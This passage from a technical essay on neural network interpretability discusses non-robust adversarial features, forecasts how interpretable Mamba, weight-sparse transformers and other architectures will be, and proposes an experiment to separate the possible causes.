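An example with two pixels shows why training favours such features. Suppose the first pixel averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each pixel alone identifies the class 84% of the time, so the best linear classifier relies on them equally. It does this by dividing each average by the variance, which gives the first pixel a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 10. A change of 0.2 is enough to move the second pixel from one class's average to the other's, but it barely affects the evidence from the first.

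These weights include a large value on a pixel that hardly varies. In a simplified model much like this one, Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training acts as if every pixel had extra variance. Adding 0.5 to both variances changes the weights to 0.67 and 0.20, which are much closer to the visible difference between the classes. Adding random noise to the training images has a similar effect.

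To test the idea on photographs, they changed each CIFAR-10 image very slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with a dog labelled as a cat, for example. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. They also ran the experiment on a simplified version of ImageNet.

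| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence because every dog in that version might be labeled "cat", so a network that learned from the visible dog would get real dogs wrong. The network must have learned mainly from the invisible changes, and what it learned also applied to ordinary photographs. In the version with random classes, the images may have picked up a little visible evidence for the new class, but too little to explain the result.

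Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on such patterns, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people. A method that produces neat pictures may do so by leaving out evidence that the network uses. This account differs from Olah's theory because these networks are not too weak to find the right concepts. A stronger network might use even more of the evidence that people can't see.

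Training on next-token prediction, like training on class labels, favors patterns that improve predictions, whether or not people would notice them. But no one can change a token imperceptibly, and any pattern in a text consists of tokens that a person can look up. Even a surprising entry in a table of skip-trigrams, such as "Ralph ... R then alph", is readable. A vision convnet can use faint patterns because class labels allow it to and pixels contain them, so both the objective and the kind of input matter.

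Non-robust features may be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are entangled with robust features, so a small pattern that looks like noise by itself might be part of what the network uses to detect something visible. Other non-robust features are accidents of the dataset and have no such connection. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes non-robust features as noise-like and meaningless to people, unlike robust features, which have recognisable edges and colours.

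Some adversarial examples don't involve predictive patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. Superposition might produce such blind spots. A note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread mentions the hypothesis that adversarial examples come partly from interference between features. This interference is essentially noise that doesn't improve the network's predictions. But it can't explain the relabelled photographs, because a network that learned only another network's noise would not have recognised real dogs and cats.

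## Predicting how interpretable a new architecture will be

Researchers proposed all four explanations after looking inside convnets and transformers, so we should expect the explanations to roughly fit those networks. A better test is to predict how easy a different architecture will be to interpret before anyone looks inside it. Each explanation suggests something to check in the network's design, training data and objective.

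| Explanation | What to check in advance | Easier to interpret if |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and kind of input | Whether inputs and outputs have names, and whether the paths between them multiply out | both are true |
| Architecture | How many quantities each gate depends on | there are few, and people can read them |
| Training data | How often training repeats the same examples | it seldom does |
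| Training objective | Whether a small model can get parts of the task entirely right | it can |

### Applying the list to Mamba

Mamba is a language model that reads text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary, called the state. It is a state-space model, a type of recurrent network. Unlike a transformer, which can look back at every earlier token, Mamba has only what remains in its state. Each layer contains many channels that work in parallel and adds its output to a residual stream. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the equations. With the state simplified to one number per channel, they describe four steps at each position *t*.

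1. A short convolution takes a weighted sum of the channel's inputs at the current position and the three before it. SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, turns this sum into x_t.
2. Part of the old state fades, and the channel adds the new input:

h_t = exp(−a Δ_t) h_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t x_t

3. The channel reads the state:

y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t

4. A gate computed from the residual stream multiplies y_t, and the layer adds a mixture of all its channels back to the stream.

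Training fixes *a* and *D*, but Δ, B and C depend on the text. Δ controls how fast the channel forgets. If *a* is 1, a hundred tokens with a Δ of 0.01 leave 37% of the old state, while one token with a Δ of 3 leaves 5%. Substituting the second step into itself gives

y_t = D x_t + Σ_{s≤t} C_t B_s Δ_s exp( −a Σ_{k=s+1}^{t} Δ_k ) x_s

The factor in front of x_s plays the same role as an attention weight in a transformer. Freezing these factors and the other gates makes Mamba linear in its input tokens, as the equivalent freezing does for a transformer.

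Mamba therefore does well on the first check, since it has tokens at both ends and paths that multiply out once the gates are fixed, but it does badly on the second. In the first layer, the convolution's sum is easy to read because each of the four tokens contributes one entry from a table, as in the text convnets of Jacovi and colleagues. But Δ, B and C combine all the channels after the SiLU, so they depend on four tokens jointly, and a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ combinations of four tokens. The exponential also contains the Δ of every token in between. So even a one-layer Mamba should be harder to read from its weights than a one-layer attention-only transformer.

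The last two checks have the same result for Mamba as for a transformer if both models predict the next token of the same text. If data and objective shape features, the two models should have similar features. Mamba may also have an induction circuit. Olsson and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer can do induction once its keys include the previous token, and Mamba's convolution supplies the previous token in every layer.

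### What researchers found in Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba with Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text collection with the same tokeniser. They trained sparse autoencoders on both models. For each transformer feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens. These correlations averaged 0.74. The average was 0.76 when they compared the transformer with a copy trained from a different random seed, so changing the architecture made little more difference than retraining the same one. Individual neurons showed almost no match.

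This is good support for the prediction about features, though the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token. Similar activations also don't guarantee similar computations. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.78 between the activations of Mamba and transformer circuits, but only 0.23 between their functions.

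In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction about induction by training small models on sequences such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the answer is 3 because 3 followed C earlier. With 256 dimensions, the transformer gave the right answer a probability of 100%, and Mamba gave it 90%. Hyena, another alternative to attention, gave it 30%.

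To see how each model did this, they replaced the earlier C with another letter, which made the answer wrong, and then restored the original activations entering the second layer at one position at a time. In the transformer, restoring them at the 3 recovered the correct answer, so the first layer had already attached C to the 3. In Mamba, usually only restoring them at the final C worked, so a single layer had done the whole task. Inside that layer, the convolution combined C and 3 at the position after the 3, and the state carried the pair forward. Mamba succeeded when the convolution covered two tokens but failed when it covered only the current one.

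The same circuit appears in Mambas trained on ordinary text. In the model that Wang and colleagues studied, the convolution in layer 17 merges a token and its successor one position late. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the same delay, which nobody has explained, in a Mamba with 370 million parameters. Their prompts name three people and then say that two of them gave something to the third. Layer 39 of 48 shifts each name forward by one position. The researchers could make the model output a different name by editing that layer's representations with averages from other prompts.

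The convolution makes this circuit convenient, but Mamba can learn a different one. Arora and colleagues also built a harder task, in which a grammar generates tree-like strings and the two symbols to associate may be several places apart. Mamba without its convolution still learned this task, using a two-layer induction circuit like a transformer's.

Transformer tools such as swapping activations between prompts therefore carried over well. But these studies all found their circuits by intervening on activations, and none multiplied the weights out into token tables. That fits the prediction that Mamba's gates would make such tables hard to produce, but it is weak evidence because the researchers had other aims.

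The list misses a possible drawback of sharing gates between channels. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied the units whose Δ is unusually large at the start of a text and at line breaks. In the original Mamba, where each channel has its own Δ, removing the channels that respond to the start of a text did far more damage than removing the same number of others. In Mamba-2, where the channels in each head share one Δ, silencing either of two sets of 254 heads had comparable effects, though the sets had only 13 heads in common. Changing the Δ values that had identified the heads raised the loss by at most 0.16 nats, but silencing the same heads raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Mamba-2 has far fewer gates to read, yet it was harder to tell what each one was for, possibly because a shared gate has to serve several purposes.

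### Transformers with most of their weights removed

Designers can also try to satisfy the second check on purpose. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron's gate then depends on a few numbers instead of hundreds, while the data and objective stay the same.

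The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when everything else in the model was fixed at its average activation. At the same loss, circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary dense models of similar ability.

The quotation-mark circuit needs only nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. These components have only 41 connections to the whole network, so a person might have found the circuit without knowing the task.

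Another circuit determines whether a list should close with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. Longer text lowers the average, which suggests that the model will mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. The bracket circuit was much harder to isolate, since its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their description have another 1,217.

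Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant gave smaller circuits and better predictions. Gao and colleagues had not managed to build interpretable models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

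The small circuits may also be partly a product of the search, because deleting enough of a network can apparently create a mechanism that the network never used. The forum post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) mostly reproduced the difference in circuit size, then ran the search on a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a phrase about a man with "is" and a phrase about a woman with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes. In another test, many of the circuits failed on prompts about two people of the same gender, although the full model got 81% of these right.

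Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided this problem in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* by removing one weight at a time. A language model wrote a short rule for when each weight matters. The researchers then tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied and checking whether this undid most of the damage. This worked reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models. In a pair of models with the same architecture, it worked for 9.6% of the nonzero weights in the sparse one and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparsity clearly helped, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable description.

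*Sparse Transformer* restricts activations instead of weights. In each MLP layer of its main model, only the eight most active of 8,192 neurons stay on. A language model described each neuron and then used the description to predict when the neuron would fire. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model, 67% for a dense model of the same width and 61% for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50% expected from guessing. By the second check, the sparse model should have been harder to interpret, because whether a neuron stays on depends on how it compares with thousands of others. The list therefore needs another check for whether the design keeps most units inactive.

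### Linear neurons, learned curves and masked text

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, combined sparse activations with neurons that have no activation function. A gating network scores a large pool of neurons and selects eight for each token in each of several parallel channels. In one channel, the layer's output is

Σ_i g_i · w_i^out ( w_i^in · z )

where *z* is the input from the residual stream, g_i is a neuron's gate, and the sum runs over the eight selected neurons. With the gates fixed, the layer is a product of matrices, like an attention head with its attention pattern fixed. The list predicts that people could easily read what a chosen neuron does but not why the network chose it.

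Interpretable designs usually perform worse than standard ones, but this one seems not to. Schug trained language models with up to 4 billion parameters at four computing budgets, and the new layer matched or beat standard MLP layers and several alternatives at the same budget. At the largest budget, a model with 1.2 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 18.2 (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better). Adding a ReLU to its neurons raised the perplexity to 21.1, and using two smoother functions instead gave 20.8 and 20.6. The budgets are measured in arithmetic operations, not training time, and current hardware handles dense layers more efficiently.

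There is much less evidence about interpretability. Schug trained a four-layer model on children's stories and compared the sets of neurons it selected for different tokens. The set for "dog" resembled those for other animals, and the sets for names resembled one another, but the closest matches for "wore" had no obvious connection to it. Schug then took prompts such as "The turtle was", which is usually followed by "slow" in the stories, and substituted the gates from a prompt about another animal or object. This moved the prediction moderately towards the other prompt's answer, with a larger effect when the gates were substituted at the noun than at the final word. The gates clearly affect the prediction, but Schug interpreted them by comparing examples rather than from the weights, as we would expect from the list. The study also included no ordinary MLP for comparison.

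Kolmogorov–Arnold networks replace the single weight on each connection with a learned curve. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, a unit with inputs v_i computes

y = Σ_i ψ_i(v_i)

and each ψ_i depends on one number, so a person can plot it. This is about as simple as a nonlinearity can be. But the curves don't multiply out across layers. If one layer adds ln u and ln v and the next applies an exponential, the result is u times v, and neither layer's curves look like multiplication. In the middle of a language model, the inputs are also unnamed dimensions of the residual stream, so a plot might show exactly how a unit responds to dimension 212 without telling anyone what dimension 212 represents.

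*Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) measured these curves throughout a small model and found that they had a simple, smooth structure. It treats the networks as useful tools for interpretability and considers separately whether they predict text well enough to replace standard layers. The list predicts smooth curves, but they are far from explaining how the model chooses a word.

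Diffusion language models change the objective instead. In the masked kind, the model fills in hidden tokens in any order, using text on both sides. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that this suits interpretability, partly because replacing a token with the mask is a natural way to test how much it matters. Going by the list, these models should be about as easy to interpret as ordinary transformers, because tokens are still the inputs and outputs, and a small model can still get many gaps right. But attention can run both ways, so an induction head could copy what came before a repeated token as well as what came after it. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) analyses induction in these models.

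### Whether small circuits survive in larger models

A forecast about a small model may not hold for a large one. Induction heads are the most encouraging example of a finding that does carry over. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), summarising earlier studies, says that such circuits recur consistently across models and scales. Mamba's one-position delay also appears at 130 million and 370 million parameters.

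The same function can be spread differently across the layers of small and large models. Jiang and Zhang removed the channels that respond to the start of a text from two Mamba models. In the 130-million-parameter model, the first layer alone accounted for 46% of the damage. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the first layer accounted for 13%, and the total damage was roughly half as large. A researcher who studied the small model and then looked only at the first layer of the large one would have missed most of the mechanism.

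The number of connections to read also grows quickly. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) describes a one-layer transformer with an MLP and 2.9 million parameters. Replacing the MLP neurons with learned features and multiplying out every path gave 331 million weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest weight from the token "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

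Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. But the useful weights still seemed to outnumber the original model's parameters. This weakens the first prediction, because a model with named inputs and exact paths can still have more connections than anyone could study, and the largest of them may be noise.

### How the tools affect the verdict

Researchers judged convnets mostly by their neurons and small transformers by their weights, so a forecast based on comparing the two could be biased by the difference in methods. In the Mamba comparison, for example, Mamba and the transformer had almost nothing in common when judged by neurons, but were nearly as alike as two copies of the transformer when judged by sparse autoencoder features. Neurons may still be more useful than this suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora,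 Wu et al., 2026) reports that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. A commenter on the forum post about unfaithful circuits suspected that recent work on neurons might have the same problem, but had not checked.

Different tools can also give different results when the right answer is known. *Sparse Transformer* tested two ways of recovering the vectors that its eight active neurons write to the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder, which uses only the layer's output, found vectors with an average similarity of 0.47 to the true ones. A transcoder, which learns to predict the output from the input, reached 0.71. A useful forecast should therefore state which method people will use and what would count as success.

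### An experiment to separate the explanations

Small convnets and small transformers have differed in architecture, input, data and objective all at once. A crossed experiment would train a network for every combination of these factors. Arora and colleagues came closest with their recall tasks, where they changed the architecture and kept the data and objective the same.

Their tree task would be a good starting point because it uses only 20 symbols, few enough to replace with handwritten characters. Networks based on attention and on convolution can also both learn it. BaseConv, a convolutional design, reached only 8.5% on the simple recall task but 89.7% on the tree task. The experiment could vary five things:

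| What varies | One setting | The other setting |
|---|---|---|
| How positions exchange information | attention | convolution |
| Nonlinear layers | ReLU | bilinear |
| Input | one token per symbol | varied drawings of each symbol |
| Training set | new strings throughout | a small set of strings, repeated |
| Objective | the answer to one question per string | every next symbol |

This gives 32 combinations, or 96 networks if each combination is trained from three random starting points. All the networks should have the same depth, roughly the same number of parameters, and the same 20 output symbols. The 35 models behind *Sparse Transformer* share one random seed and one order of training data, and the networks here could do the same wherever their settings allow. Kim and colleagues found that a network needs an extra layer to recognise varied drawings, so the token networks should have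 that layer too.

Accuracy is harder to hold constant, because a network trained on a few repeated strings will probably do worse on new ones. The researchers could save each network at several points in training and compare versions with similar accuracy on new strings. Otherwise they might mistake a difference in ability for a difference in interpretability.

To measure interpretability, a person would have a fixed amount of time to study each network and write down how it finds the answer. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of their circuits, so 96 networks would take about 96 working days. The main score would be how well the written account predicts the network's answers on new strings and after someone swaps activations between strings. Someone trying to prove the account wrong should choose some of the swaps, because a faulty account can still pass a test that deletes every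 part of the network it leaves out. A separate score would count the neurons that people can describe well enough to predict when they fire.

If ReLUs are the main obstacle, the bilinear networks should score higher with both tokens and drawings. If pixels are the obstacle, the token networks should score higher whichever nonlinear layer they use. If repetition matters, scores would differ between networks that differ only in their training set, and if the objective matters, they would differ between networks that differ only in what they predict. Because the design includes every combination, it could also detect interactions between causes, such as repetition doing much more harm with drawings than with tokens.

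Twenty symbols would create far less superposition than thousands of rare words do. Repeating part of the experiment with several thousand symbols, most of them rare, would show whether the same causes still matter when features have to share neurons.
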